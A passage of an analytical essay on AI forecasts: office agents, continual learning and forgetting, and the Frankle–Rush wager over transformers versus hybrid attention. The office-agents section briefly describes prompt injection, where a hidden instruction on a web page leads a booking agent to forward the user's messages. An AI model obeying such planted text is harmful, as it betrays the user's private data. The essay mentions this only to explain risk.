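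Informal use is also weak evidence for the stronger half of Altman's forecast, that agents might materially change companies' output. If an employee secretly saves an hour a day and spends it on something else, the company's output hasn't changed.

### How the two forecasts did

Altman's forecast, read literally, came true in software. Coding agents were doing paid work by the end of 2025, and they had arguably changed output at Anthropic, where AI wrote most of the code by January 2026. But the forecast referred to "the workforce" and "companies", which led people to expect a change across the economy, and nothing like that had happened by December. Office agents reached large numbers of organisations in 2026, so he was at least months early about work outside software. It is still too soon to say how early he was about the output of ordinary companies.

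His February prediction that people would mostly spend their time in 2025 as they had in 2024 was more accurate but got much less attention.

Karpathy was right that the industry promised too much for 2025. But his remark that agents "just don't work" was out of date for programming within weeks, as he acknowledged in February 2026. This doesn't refute his ten-year estimate, which was for an agent that could stand in for an employee at any kind of computer work. It shows that even a close observer may get little warning, since he used these tools every day and gave no hint in October that they were about to become reliable.

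### Why offices changed more slowly than programming

A developer on OpenRouter can easily try another model by changing a name in the request. Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens there in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. But switching gets harder once people build something around a model. About 40% of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had found the first model that solved their problem and then fitted their systems to it. A firm that has fitted its procedures to older software faces the same difficulty on a larger scale.

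Integration matters too, because a capable model is of little use if it can't reach the files and programs a job requires. Anthropic rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself. The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and about two thirds of the gap comes from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. For a blog post, the median conversation in chat or Cowork takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contains a single human prompt.

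Claude Code sessions more often run on Anthropic's strongest models, which may partly explain the gap. But among sessions that used the same model, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. The users may matter too, since someone comfortable with Claude Code has probably had more practice at delegating. Either way, with the right software and the habit of using it, office workers could have used an agent for more of their work even without better models.

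Reliability is harder to achieve in office work, partly because there is often nothing to check the result against. A coding agent can run the tests and try again, but no program can determine whether a report to the board stresses the right things. This also makes the skill harder to train, because RLVR needs a checker. It also needs some early successes, as Karpathy learned years ago at OpenAI when he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent started without a language model's knowledge and pressed keys more or less at random, so it almost never earned a reward. He now thinks the project was far too early.

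Even a good language model can do poorly on an unusual task. Karpathy found coding agents useful for routine code but unhelpful on his own project, nanochat, because they kept treating his code as if it did things in the usual way. Many offices have procedures that exist nowhere else, and an agent may make the same mistake there.

Permissions are another obstacle. To book a hotel room, an agent needs a payment card and probably access to email, and it has to read web pages written by strangers. One of those pages could contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's messages, and the agent might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. At the end of 2024, Willison considered it the main reason to doubt agents. By then, people had been discussing the problem for more than two years with little progress. Coding agents are vulnerable too, but a programmer can confine one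 to a single folder and undo its changes, which is much easier than taking back an email or a payment.

Firms also have a legal reason for caution, because they remain responsible for what their software tells people. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A firm takes on more risk with an agent that can sign contracts or issue refunds than with a chatbot that only gives information, so it has good reason to have a person approve these actions, even if the agent is usually right.

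Finally, new employees make mistakes too, but they learn from them. After a few months, they know which supplier is always late and how the manager likes reports written. Karpathy complained that people couldn't just tell an agent something and expect it to remember. Software can store notes for the agent to read next time, but someone has to make sure that the right notes are there and that the agent uses them. Until that changes, a firm that uses an agent has to keep repeating some of the training that a human employee would need only once.

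## The forecast that continual learning would be solved in 2026

Karpathy found that models lacked what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning from their work after release without losing what they already knew. Several prominent people have forecast when models will gain this ability, and the earliest deadline is the end of December 2026.

### Why a released model stops learning

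Developers freeze a model's weights before release, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change the weights. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up saved chat information in a separate database, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

Freezing the weights is partly a precaution. If every user's feedback changed them, hostile users could teach the model to be racist. Well-meaning users would probably damage it too, because a neural network that trains only on new material can abruptly lose old knowledge. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large language models.

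It happens because the same weights store many things at once. Take a model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, which calculates

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose both weights are 1, so the model correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1. A developer then trains it on one new example, with inputs 1 and 0 and a right answer of 3. Because the second input is 0, w₂ doesn't affect the error, and training doesn't change it. Training raises w₁ to 3, so the model gets the new example right but now answers 4 to the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, but training won't reach them unless the developer includes the old example too.

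Including old examples is called replay, and OpenAI did something similar when it mixed pre-training text into InstructGPT's later training. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes access to old data during training as the most reliable protection against forgetting. But the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

### How much a model forgets

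*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) compared three ways of teaching a model new facts and measured how much each one lowered the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. The score is F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. The last column of the table applies each drop to an imaginary model that started with a score of 40.

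| Method | What training changes | Drop in F1 | A score of 40 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | all the weights | 89% | 4.4 |
| LoRA | a small set of added weights | 71% | 11.6 |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | a few slots in a memory layer | 11% | 35.6 |

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A square table of weights with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA can represent the correction as the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together have only 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. Training the correction therefore takes fewer computing resources than training all the weights, and Google lets business customers use LoRA to adapt its Gemini models. The model can still forget a lot, even though its original weights haven't changed, because the correction also affects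 its answers to old questions. Removing the correction brings back the old knowledge, but the model then loses the new facts.

Sparse memory fine-tuning needs a model with a memory layer, a large table of slots of which the model reads only a few at a time. The researchers update only the slots that the new fact uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely. One way to choose them is TF-IDF, a formula from search engines. In a simple version,

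score = share of reads on the new text × log(background batches ÷ background batches that read the slot)

Suppose two slots each account for 5% of the reads on the new text. The model reads slot A in 10 of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, and slot B in 900. With natural logarithms, A scores 0.23 and B about 0.005. Training would change A but not B, because much of the model's existing knowledge may depend on B.

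The model with the 11% drop learned as much as those trained with the other two methods, so it didn't forget less just because it learned less. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models after pre-training and also reports little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning made the models much worse at the GSM8K mathematics problems. These results are encouraging, but learning a job is much harder than learning a list of facts.

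### Five forecasts with different standards

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, did much to draw public attention to continual learning. In a June 2025 essay, he called the lack of it a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his podcast, and struggled to get the kind of work from them that he would get from a person. Others were more optimistic.

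| Forecaster | Date | Words | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | August 2025 | "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems" | none |
| Ilya Sutskever | 25 November 2025 | "I think like 5 to 20" years | November 2045 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 2 December 2025 | "may take another 5 to 10 years" | December 2035 |
| Sholto Douglas | by January 2026 | "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | December 2026 |
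| Dario Amodei | 13 February 2026 | "a good chance" of solving it "within the next year or two" | February 2028 |

Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made his forecast on the No Priors podcast, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). His is the only forecast with a deadline in 2026, but the word "satisfying" is very vague.

The long forecasts set a much higher standard. Sutskever was answering Patel's question about a system that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman. He imagined releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that would know little at first and learn to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work.

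Patel's estimate of 5 to 10 years was also for human-level learning. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he compared continual learning to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could work well, and developers have been improving it since. He expected continual learning to improve gradually too, and predicted that in 2026 "labs will probably release something" that "they call continual learning". So Patel and Douglas could both have been right if a useful first version had arrived in 2026.

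Patel's main evidence was that the companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be a waste if models were about to learn such things on the job. One reply is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for browsers, but thought most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company, which nobody can teach in advance.

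Amodei doubted that continual learning mattered so much. In the February interview he told Patel that ordinary training combined with in-context learning might be enough for AI to bring in trillions of dollars. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, went further and called it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts researchers because it is so interesting. He expected larger systems to end up with something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. People who agree with Lambert would be satisfied if a model got better at its work without any change to its weights.

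### Notes and long context

The simplest substitute for learning is a file of notes, which the harness puts into the model's context at the start of each session. The weights stay the same, but the agent may do better because it has more information.

Amodei's best example is programming. A new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, while a coding agent can read much of it at the start of a task. He said Anthropic seldom heard complaints that Claude Code lacked a year's experience at the company. Patel replied that programmers are unusual because so much of what they need to know is written down in one place. Both points seem right, and they help explain why coding agents became useful before office agents.

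The largest context windows hold one to two million tokens. The maximum has hardly grown since Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which already held two million. Spread over the about 125 working days in six months, two million tokens would allow 16,000 a day, or around 12,000 words. That is plenty for careful notes, but not for every document, email and failed attempt that a busy agent would see.

Longer context windows need more memory because the software stores the results of earlier attention calculations for every token. Models also tend to use the text less well as it gets longer. Amodei called this an engineering problem and thought developers could solve it by training on longer contexts.

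Good notes don't help a model that uses them badly. *When Memories Get Good* describes how Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing up a note about apples in conversations where it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored the note. The post predicts that this kind of memory will become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027" as models get better at judging which notes matter.

By September 2026 Patel was advertising an agent that worked this way. A sponsor's message for xAI's Grok Bot, on the page for Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, says that his team has the agent use a file of his preferences to suggest edits, and also has it pick out promising clips. In February he had told Amodei that models did perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job" of finding clips, and that he couldn't help them improve as he could an employee. A preferences file at least partly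 addresses that problem. But this was a paid advertisement, and two months later Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still complained that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor".

### Fast and slow memory

Some researchers want to change the architecture instead, using the brain as a rough guide. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. A standard language model has nothing like the hippocampus.

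Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger frozen model. The small network updates its own weights as it processes text, whenever the text differs from what it predicted. The system can therefore learn during use without changing the weights that hold its general knowledge.

In November 2025 Google generalised the idea into an approach called Nested Learning, in which parts of the network update at different speeds. One block might change every few hundred tokens and another only after a million, so that passing details don't disturb lasting knowledge. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer and scored higher on tests of common-sense reasoning. Hope and Titans also beat several rival designs at finding a particular detail in a long text.

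But Hope is a research prototype, and these tests don't show whether it could get better at a job over several weeks. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said the results did not resolve the problem of forgetting, though they suggested that updating at several speeds could reduce it.

### Retraining from use

Cursor, the code-editor company, has come closest to making a product that learns from its users. Its Tab feature suggests code as a programmer types. Cursor trains the Tab model with reinforcement learning on how programmers use it, and releases new weights every two hours, according to Latent Space. Programmers accept or ignore suggestions all day, so the company gets plenty of feedback.

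Cursor also built its larger model, Composer, around real use. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model's weights have limited capacity, so a model trained to use all of it for programming in Cursor can be better at that work and cheaper to run. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, said in September that Cursor tests an updated Composer every five hours, releases it if the score on an internal benchmark has risen, and otherwise discards it.

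Cursor's models learn from all their users at once, however. If most programmers like short comments and one likes long ones, training on their combined feedback will favour short comments. The programmer who likes long ones gets a model that is better on average but hasn't learned to work with that programmer in particular.

Separate updates for each customer would fix this, but they cause forgetting again. In 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill says that when a developer makes many small updates for a single firm using supervised fine-tuning or on-policy distillation, the model starts losing general abilities after a few hundred updates. Reinforcement learning, by O'Neill's account, changes the weights much less, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra added that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving,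 which is why developers return to training a new base.

O'Neill, Millidge and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, expected developers to release new versions ever more often, from every three months to every week, every day and finally every hour. They thought continual learning would really be solved by then. (In the scenario *AI 2027*, continual learning starts in much the same way.) Hourly releases would keep a model up to date on public events and common software, but they would help it recall which of a firm's suppliers is always late only if the developer trained it on that firm's records.

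Even a model that never forgot anything might learn too slowly. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that models learn from examples during training about a millionth as efficiently as humans. In programming, developers make up for this by letting a thousand copies of a model attempt the same task. Nobody can run the same court case or election a thousand times, so an agent in those fields would have to learn from very few examples. Learning from so few examples may be a harder problem than forgetting, which Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

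### Two ways to settle the forecast

Douglas's forecast needs resolution criteria before anyone can grade it. One possibility is to judge by function:

*By 31 December 2026, a widely sold AI product that has worked with one user for eight weeks does that user's new tasks clearly better than a fresh copy of the same product.*

Without the comparison with a fresh copy, a product could seem to learn just because its developer had released a better model in the meantime.

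The other possibility is to judge by mechanism:

*By 31 December 2026, a leading developer has released a model whose weights change because of one user's work, and the change lasts into later sessions.*

An agent with well-kept notes would probably meet the function criterion, at least for office work that depends on local knowledge, because the fresh copy would lack information such as the format of the monthly report and what the manager disliked about the last one. But it wouldn't meet the mechanism criterion, since deleting the notes would return it to its starting state.

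Cursor shows the opposite combination. The weights of its Tab model change in response to use, so it would meet a mechanism criterion that allowed for pooled feedback. But a new user gets the same weights as someone who has used Tab for months. If nothing else about the product adapts to the user, it doesn't meet the function criterion.

| | Improves at one user's job | Weights change from use |
|---|---|---|
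| Agent with a notes file | probably | no |
| Cursor's Tab | not through its weights | yes, from all users together |
| LoRA trained on one firm's data | possibly | only when someone retrains it |
| Titans and Hope | untested on a job | yes, in research models |

There is no good public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had met the one-user criterion by early December 2026. Amodei said in February that Anthropic was still working on continual learning. In June, Patel criticised the leading companies for not training on data from their models' use, although serving users takes up 30–50% of the companies' computation. The researchers he brought together in September also treated the problem as unsolved. This evidence is mostly indirect, and a company could have working systems that it hasn't announced.

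A company might also decide not to release such a model. Goodhart points out that customers trust software partly because it works the same way from day to day, and a model that kept learning might behave differently for each of them. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) adds that many methods of testing and aligning models assume that the model stays the same. A safety test is less reassuring if the weights have changed since it was run. A forecast about what research can do may therefore come true well before the same forecast about products.

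Douglas's forecast looks wrong on any strict reading, unless a developer makes a major release in the last weeks of December. Notes made agents more useful in 2026, but they were already in use when he made the forecast, and "solved" suggests much more than better notes. Someone who wanted only more useful agents might still be satisfied.

Amodei's February forecast of "a year or two" has two months left if it means one year and fourteen if it means two. The longer reading would also cover Raschka's 2027 date. Amodei made a more testable forecast in the same interview. Patel asked when he would be as happy with an AI as with a human video editor after six months of working together, and Amodei guessed one to three years, calling it "more like a 50/50 thing". In November 2026, nine months later, Patel said this still hadn't happened.

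## The wager that the transformer would still lead in 2027

The forecasts about pre-training, code, agents and continual learning all predicted change, but by October 2022 Jonathan Frankle, an AI researcher then at Harvard, had bet that the transformer would still lead in language processing on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech had bet that it wouldn't.

In early December 2026, Frankle looked almost certain to win. But by then developers had removed full attention, the transformer's central mechanism, from about three quarters of the layers in some of the strongest open-weight models.

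### What attention computes

For every token, an attention layer calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query describes what kind of information would help the model process this token. The key describes what kind of information the token can supply to others, and the value holds that information. The software stacks the lists for all the tokens as rows in three tables, Q, K and V, and calculates

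softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of each key. QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens. To get a score, the software multiplies one token's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Dividing by √d stops longer lists from producing larger scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so each token's weights are positive and add up to 1.

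Take a sentence that begins "Anna lost her", and treat each word as one token. Suppose d is 4 and the query for "her" is (2, 0, 1, 1). (Real models use much longer lists.)

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| lost | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| her | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |

The layer's output for "her" is 0.67 times the value for "Anna", plus 0.09 times the value for "lost", plus 0.24 times the value for "her" itself. The model can therefore use information about Anna to predict what she lost.

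A language model compares each token with itself and all earlier ones, so three tokens take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 comparisons. A text of n tokens takes n(n + 1)/2, which is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. Ten times as much text therefore takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. The software also keeps every earlier key and value in memory, so memory use grows in proportion to the text. Both the computation and the memory use matter more now that agents work through very long histories.

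### The terms and the two men's reasons

The proposition, which Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces, is that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art "in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing". (Manifold is a site where people bet play money on future events.)

Rush explained his side in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush* (2022). He was interested in S4, a new design that worked differently from a transformer and did well on some tasks. He had also prepared a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years and concluded that nothing important had. Code from 2017 would still look much like the code in use. He took the bet because he wanted to believe that someone in a lab with a small budget could invent something radically new.

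But he also said "I think I'm going to lose this bet". Developers of very large models have to plan years ahead, so he expected them to avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He described a loop in which chipmakers build hardware for transformers because transformers work, and that hardware makes it harder for other architectures to compete.

Frankle gave his reasons two years later, in Unsupervised Learning's *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle* (2024). According to a summary by TubeGraph, he thinks science advances in large leaps separated by long periods of consolidation. The field took about a generation to get from the LSTM, the previous leading design for language, to the transformer. He considers it a beginner's mistake to think the next big thing is always around the corner. He doesn't claim the transformer is inherently better, and accepts that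 LSTMs might have done well if researchers had put as much effort into scaling them.

So the two men largely agreed about why the transformer would last. But Frankle's "generation" is a weak base rate, because it comes from one change of architecture.

### The odds

In May 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a similar question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (will_aldred and elifland, 2024). Forecasters on the question put the chance at 72% that autumn (13 forecasters), 90% by September 2025 (16 forecasters) and 98% in November 2025 (19 forecasters).

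The 72% implied a 28% chance of replacement. In autumn 2024, Metaculus forecasters also gave an 85% chance that architectures derived from the transformer would still lead in December 2025. If the two questions mean roughly the same thing, the chance of then lasting another year was 0.72 ÷ 0.85, or about 85%. The forecasters apparently saw about a 15% risk of replacement in each year. A year later, they put the risk for the remaining 13 months at 2%.

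Traders on Manifold were much less sure than forecasters on Metaculus, giving the transformer 56% in August 2025. By April 2026 they gave it 64%, and the number of traders had grown only from 126 to 129. The wording doesn't explain the gap, because Manifold's "Transformer-like" is easier to satisfy than Metaculus's "transformer models". Traders may have worried about how the phrase would be interpreted, or had little reason to tie up play money for so long.

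With so few people taking part, neither figure deserves much weight. A forecaster who said 98% will beat one who said 64% by only 0.6 bits if Frankle wins, but will trail by 4.2 bits if he loses.

One Manifold trader who had bet against the transformer sold their position because researchers seemed likely to stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement-learning ideas such as GRPO instead. This is a plausible reason for the architecture to stay stable, since developers can change their methods quickly in one area partly because they leave another alone.

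### Cheaper substitutes for attention

Linear attention removes the softmax from the formula, which lets the software multiply the tables in a different order:

(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

The left side needs a score for every pair of tokens. On the right side, KᵀV is a d × d table, however long the text is. The model updates this table, called the state, with each new token. If d is 128, the state holds 16,384 numbers. Full attention stores a key and a value for every token, or 25.6 million numbers after 100,000 tokens.

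A table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so newer versions manage it more carefully. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba's Qwen models use, looks up the value stored under the new token's key, compares it with the new value and writes part of the difference. For a single number, the rule is

new state = α × old state + β × (new value − α × old state)

where α controls how fast old information fades and β how strongly the layer writes. If the old state is 10, the new value is 13, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5, the state becomes 9 + 0.5 × (13 − 9) = 11.

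Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lets different rows of the state fade at different rates. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA lowered the loss of test models by about 0.02 and improved mathematics scores by about 2–6 percentage points.

State-space models, such as S4 and its successor Mamba, also carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next. Researchers derived them differently, but Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* notes that their equations resemble those of linear attention. Mamba and two other designs without full attention, Hyena and RWKV, have stayed below 15 billion parameters, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026).

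Diffusion language models start with text in which most or all of the tokens are missing, then fill in and revise many positions over several rounds. This changes how the model writes, but the network inside can still be a transformer. When asked about diffusion in 2022, Rush wasn't sure whether a diffusion model built from transformer blocks would count under the wager, and said he would have to talk to Frankle.

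The most widely adopted substitute is a hybrid that keeps full attention in some layers. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains that hybrids do this because purely linear models may lose some ability to retrieve details from far back in a text.

### Which models are hybrids

The layer counts below for Qwen3.5 come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), and those for the Kimi models come from Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

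| Model | Released | Layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (80 billion parameters) | September 2025 | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | early 2026 | 15 of 60 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | July 2026 | 24 of 93 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (125 billion) | August 2026 | 1 in 4, later made sparse |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | none, but 24 of 93 use sparse attention |
| AliceAI-Foundation (80 billion) | November 2026 | 1 in 4 |

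NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models mix information between tokens mostly with Mamba-2 layers, plus "a select few" attention layers (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). The largest model has 550 billion parameters.

In sparse attention, a small scoring network called an indexer picks the earlier tokens that look most relevant, and the layer attends only to those. Kimi K3.1 Pro selects up to 2,048 tokens for each query. The usual indexer still has to score every earlier token, so although each comparison takes little compute, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Alibaba reduces this work by scoring small blocks of tokens. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that at a million tokens, this attention ran 7.6 times as fast as full attention when reading a prompt and 4.9 times as fast when writing. These figures cover only the attention calculation, so the whole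 model speeds up by less.

### What the hybrids gain

The largest claimed gains are hard to attribute to the hybrid design. *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs* reports that the model performed about as well as conventional models with 32 billion parameters, using less than 10% of the training computation. But Qwen3-Next uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, which alone could account for the saving, since 3 ÷ 32 is about 9%. The hybrid layers probably matter more for its speed on texts longer than 32,000 tokens, where it runs over ten times as fast.

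NVIDIA's comparisons have the same weakness, because the models compared differ in many ways besides attention. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports five times the output speed of other leading open models at similar accuracy, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports up to 2.2 times the output speed of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Kimi (2026) estimates that K3 uses computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that figure includes gains from better data and training recipes.

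In a cleaner test, Alibaba trained three models with 25 billion parameters each on the same 480 billion tokens. The ordinary transformer, with full attention in every layer, averaged 49.87 on nine benchmarks. A hybrid that mixed full-attention layers with layers that could see only the last 128 tokens averaged 51.15, and a hybrid that used Gated DeltaNet for those other layers averaged 53.81. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the ordinary transformer on eight of the nine benchmarks and lost on one of the two coding tests.

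The developers of Kimi Linear, a smaller predecessor of K3, tested different ratios of linear to full attention layers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) as 5.77 with full attention throughout, 5.66 with an equal mix, 5.65 with three linear layers for each full attention layer, and 5.70 with seven. The equal mix did almost as well as three to one but used twice as many full attention layers, which need more compute. The best hybrid's loss was only about 0.02 lower than that of full attention, so on this measure the hybrid was slightly better and also used less compute.

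*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with a similar transformer, Olmo 3, over 6 trillion training tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss and its score on a general knowledge test with significantly fewer tokens. These tests are good evidence for hybrids at moderate size, although nobody has published an equally clean comparison at the size of K3.

Memory is the easiest gain to check. If three quarters of the layers don't store keys and values, the memory used for keys and values should fall by about 75%. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) gives a reduction of 75–90% for linear-attention models.

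It is less clear whether hybrids lead the field. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says K3 topped WebDev Arena, a coding leaderboard based on blind comparisons, within hours of its launch. Kimi itself ranks K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish how many attention layers their models have, so outsiders can't tell whether those models are hybrids too.

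### How far "transformer-like" stretches

Full attention is only one of the parts that developers have exchanged since 2017.

| Part | Original transformer | Models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall layout | an encoder and a decoder | usually the decoder alone |
| Word order | a pattern added to each token | rotations within attention (Qwen3.8), or no explicit signal (Kimi K3) |
| Layers between the attention layers | one network for every token | many "experts", with 16 of 896 active for each token in K3 |
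| Connections between layers | one running total | four parallel streams (Qwen3.8), or weighted links to earlier layers (K3) |
| Input | a list of numbers for each token | an extra list for short sequences of tokens (Qwen3.8) |

Rush's remark that code from 2017 would still look familiar no longer holds for these models. More of the design seems to have changed in the four years after he made the bet than in the five years before.

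K3 is a transformer if the definition requires only some layers to use full attention, but not if it requires most layers to. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a separate market on artificial general intelligence, requires attention to do most of the mixing between tokens and counts linear attention as attention. K3 would meet that definition, but Nemotron 3 probably wouldn't because most of its mixing layers are Mamba-2, although the equations behind Mamba-2 and linear attention are closely related.

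The wager's term "transformer-like" is broad, which favours Frankle. One trader reports that Rush said a model made of many experts is still a transformer if the experts are transformers. A model such as K3, which uses attention in every fourth layer and linear attention in the rest, would also be hard to exclude. Frankle could still lose if the leading closed models use something very different, but there is no sign of that, and an architecture that has led for years rarely loses its lead in any given month.

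But Rush was partly right about where new ideas would come from. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* explains that Gated DeltaNet gets its method of fading old information from Mamba-2, which belongs to the same line of research as S4. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 now use designs related to S4, which inspired his bet. He would have won a bet that the largest open-weight model of 2026 would use full attention in fewer than half of its layers.

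That change was also fast. The hybrid design went from an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 in ten months. A forecast in September 2025 that leading open-weight developers would replace most of their attention layers within a year would have been right. A forecast that they would abandon the transformer would have been debatable at best, because it depends on the definition of "transformer".

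### Why developers keep an architecture

Rush pointed out that the transformer's inventors chose their form of attention partly because it runs efficiently. It consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do extremely fast. Naveen Rao of Databricks told the investment firm a16z that a standard architecture also helps new hardware vendors enter the market, and their chips then give developers another reason to keep that architecture.

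A new kind of layer needs new software before it can compete. Alibaba wrote its own library for Gated DeltaNet, which runs the forward calculation two to three times as fast as an existing version. Moonshot had to adapt the software that reuses earlier calculations when requests start with the same text, because KDA doesn't store separate keys and values for every token.

Changes can also look harmless in a small test but cause trouble much later. When Alibaba removed the signal for word order from its full-attention layers, pre-training results hardly changed, but after post-training the model was much more likely to keep writing without stopping. Another change barely affected loss at first but did harm as training continued. A developer that discovers such a problem near the end of a large run may lose months of work.

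Replacing one part at a time reduces that risk. Moonshot tested its design on a 48-billion-parameter model before building K3. Alibaba trained smaller models at four times the best learning rate to see whether they became unstable. It added sparse attention late in pre-training, after using about 2 billion tokens to train the indexer to imitate full attention. This caution allows quite rapid change, provided each new part fits into the old structure.

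### The argument for a replacement

Altman has said he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find" that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. The blogger Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, thinks Altman is probably right, and cites mathematical work suggesting that better engineering can't stop the compute needed for full attention from growing quadratically with sequence length.

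This limit explains why developers want a substitute, but it doesn't show that a more efficient design can do the same job. A fixed-size state saves memory by discarding information, so hybrids keep some attention to retrieve details exactly. Hybrids have also made a complete replacement less urgent, because a new design must now outperform models that already avoid most of the compute and memory use of full attention. Their remaining attention still requires a lot of both if texts get long enough.

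Another of Rush's arguments for continuing the search is that it would be quite a coincidence if the architecture that runs fastest on current hardware were also the most intelligent. In the abstract for his 2023 MLSys talk, *Do we need Attention?*, he called it an open question whether attention was central to the success of large language models or whether alternatives deserved large-scale systems of their own. The hybrids partly answer this, since most attention layers turned out to be replaceable, but the leading open-weight developers haven't yet found it worthwhile to remove the rest.

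More radical designs continue to appear. In October 2025, TWIML AI's *Recurrence and Attention for Long-Context Transformers with Jacob Buckman* (2025) presented Power Retention. Its developer, Manifest AI, promised that it would make training more than 10 times as fast and use more than 100 times as fast. If those gains held at full scale without a loss of quality, developers would have a strong reason to risk switching. But the large hybrids released since then use Gated DeltaNet, KDA or Mamba-2 instead.

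## AI systems that help to develop AI methods

Until about 2025, people did nearly all the research behind new training methods. In 2026 AI did a growing share of it, which is the main reason to expect methods to change faster than they have since 2020. If a method used to take a year to develop and AI halves that time, anyone who forecasts from past development times will expect it six months too late.

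The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that this hadn't happened yet and wasn't inevitable. Forecasts over months depend instead on how much AI already speeds up research that people still direct.

### Which steps AI does

A new method usually goes through five steps. Somebody has an idea, writes the code, tries it on a small model, uses it in a large training run and evaluates the result.

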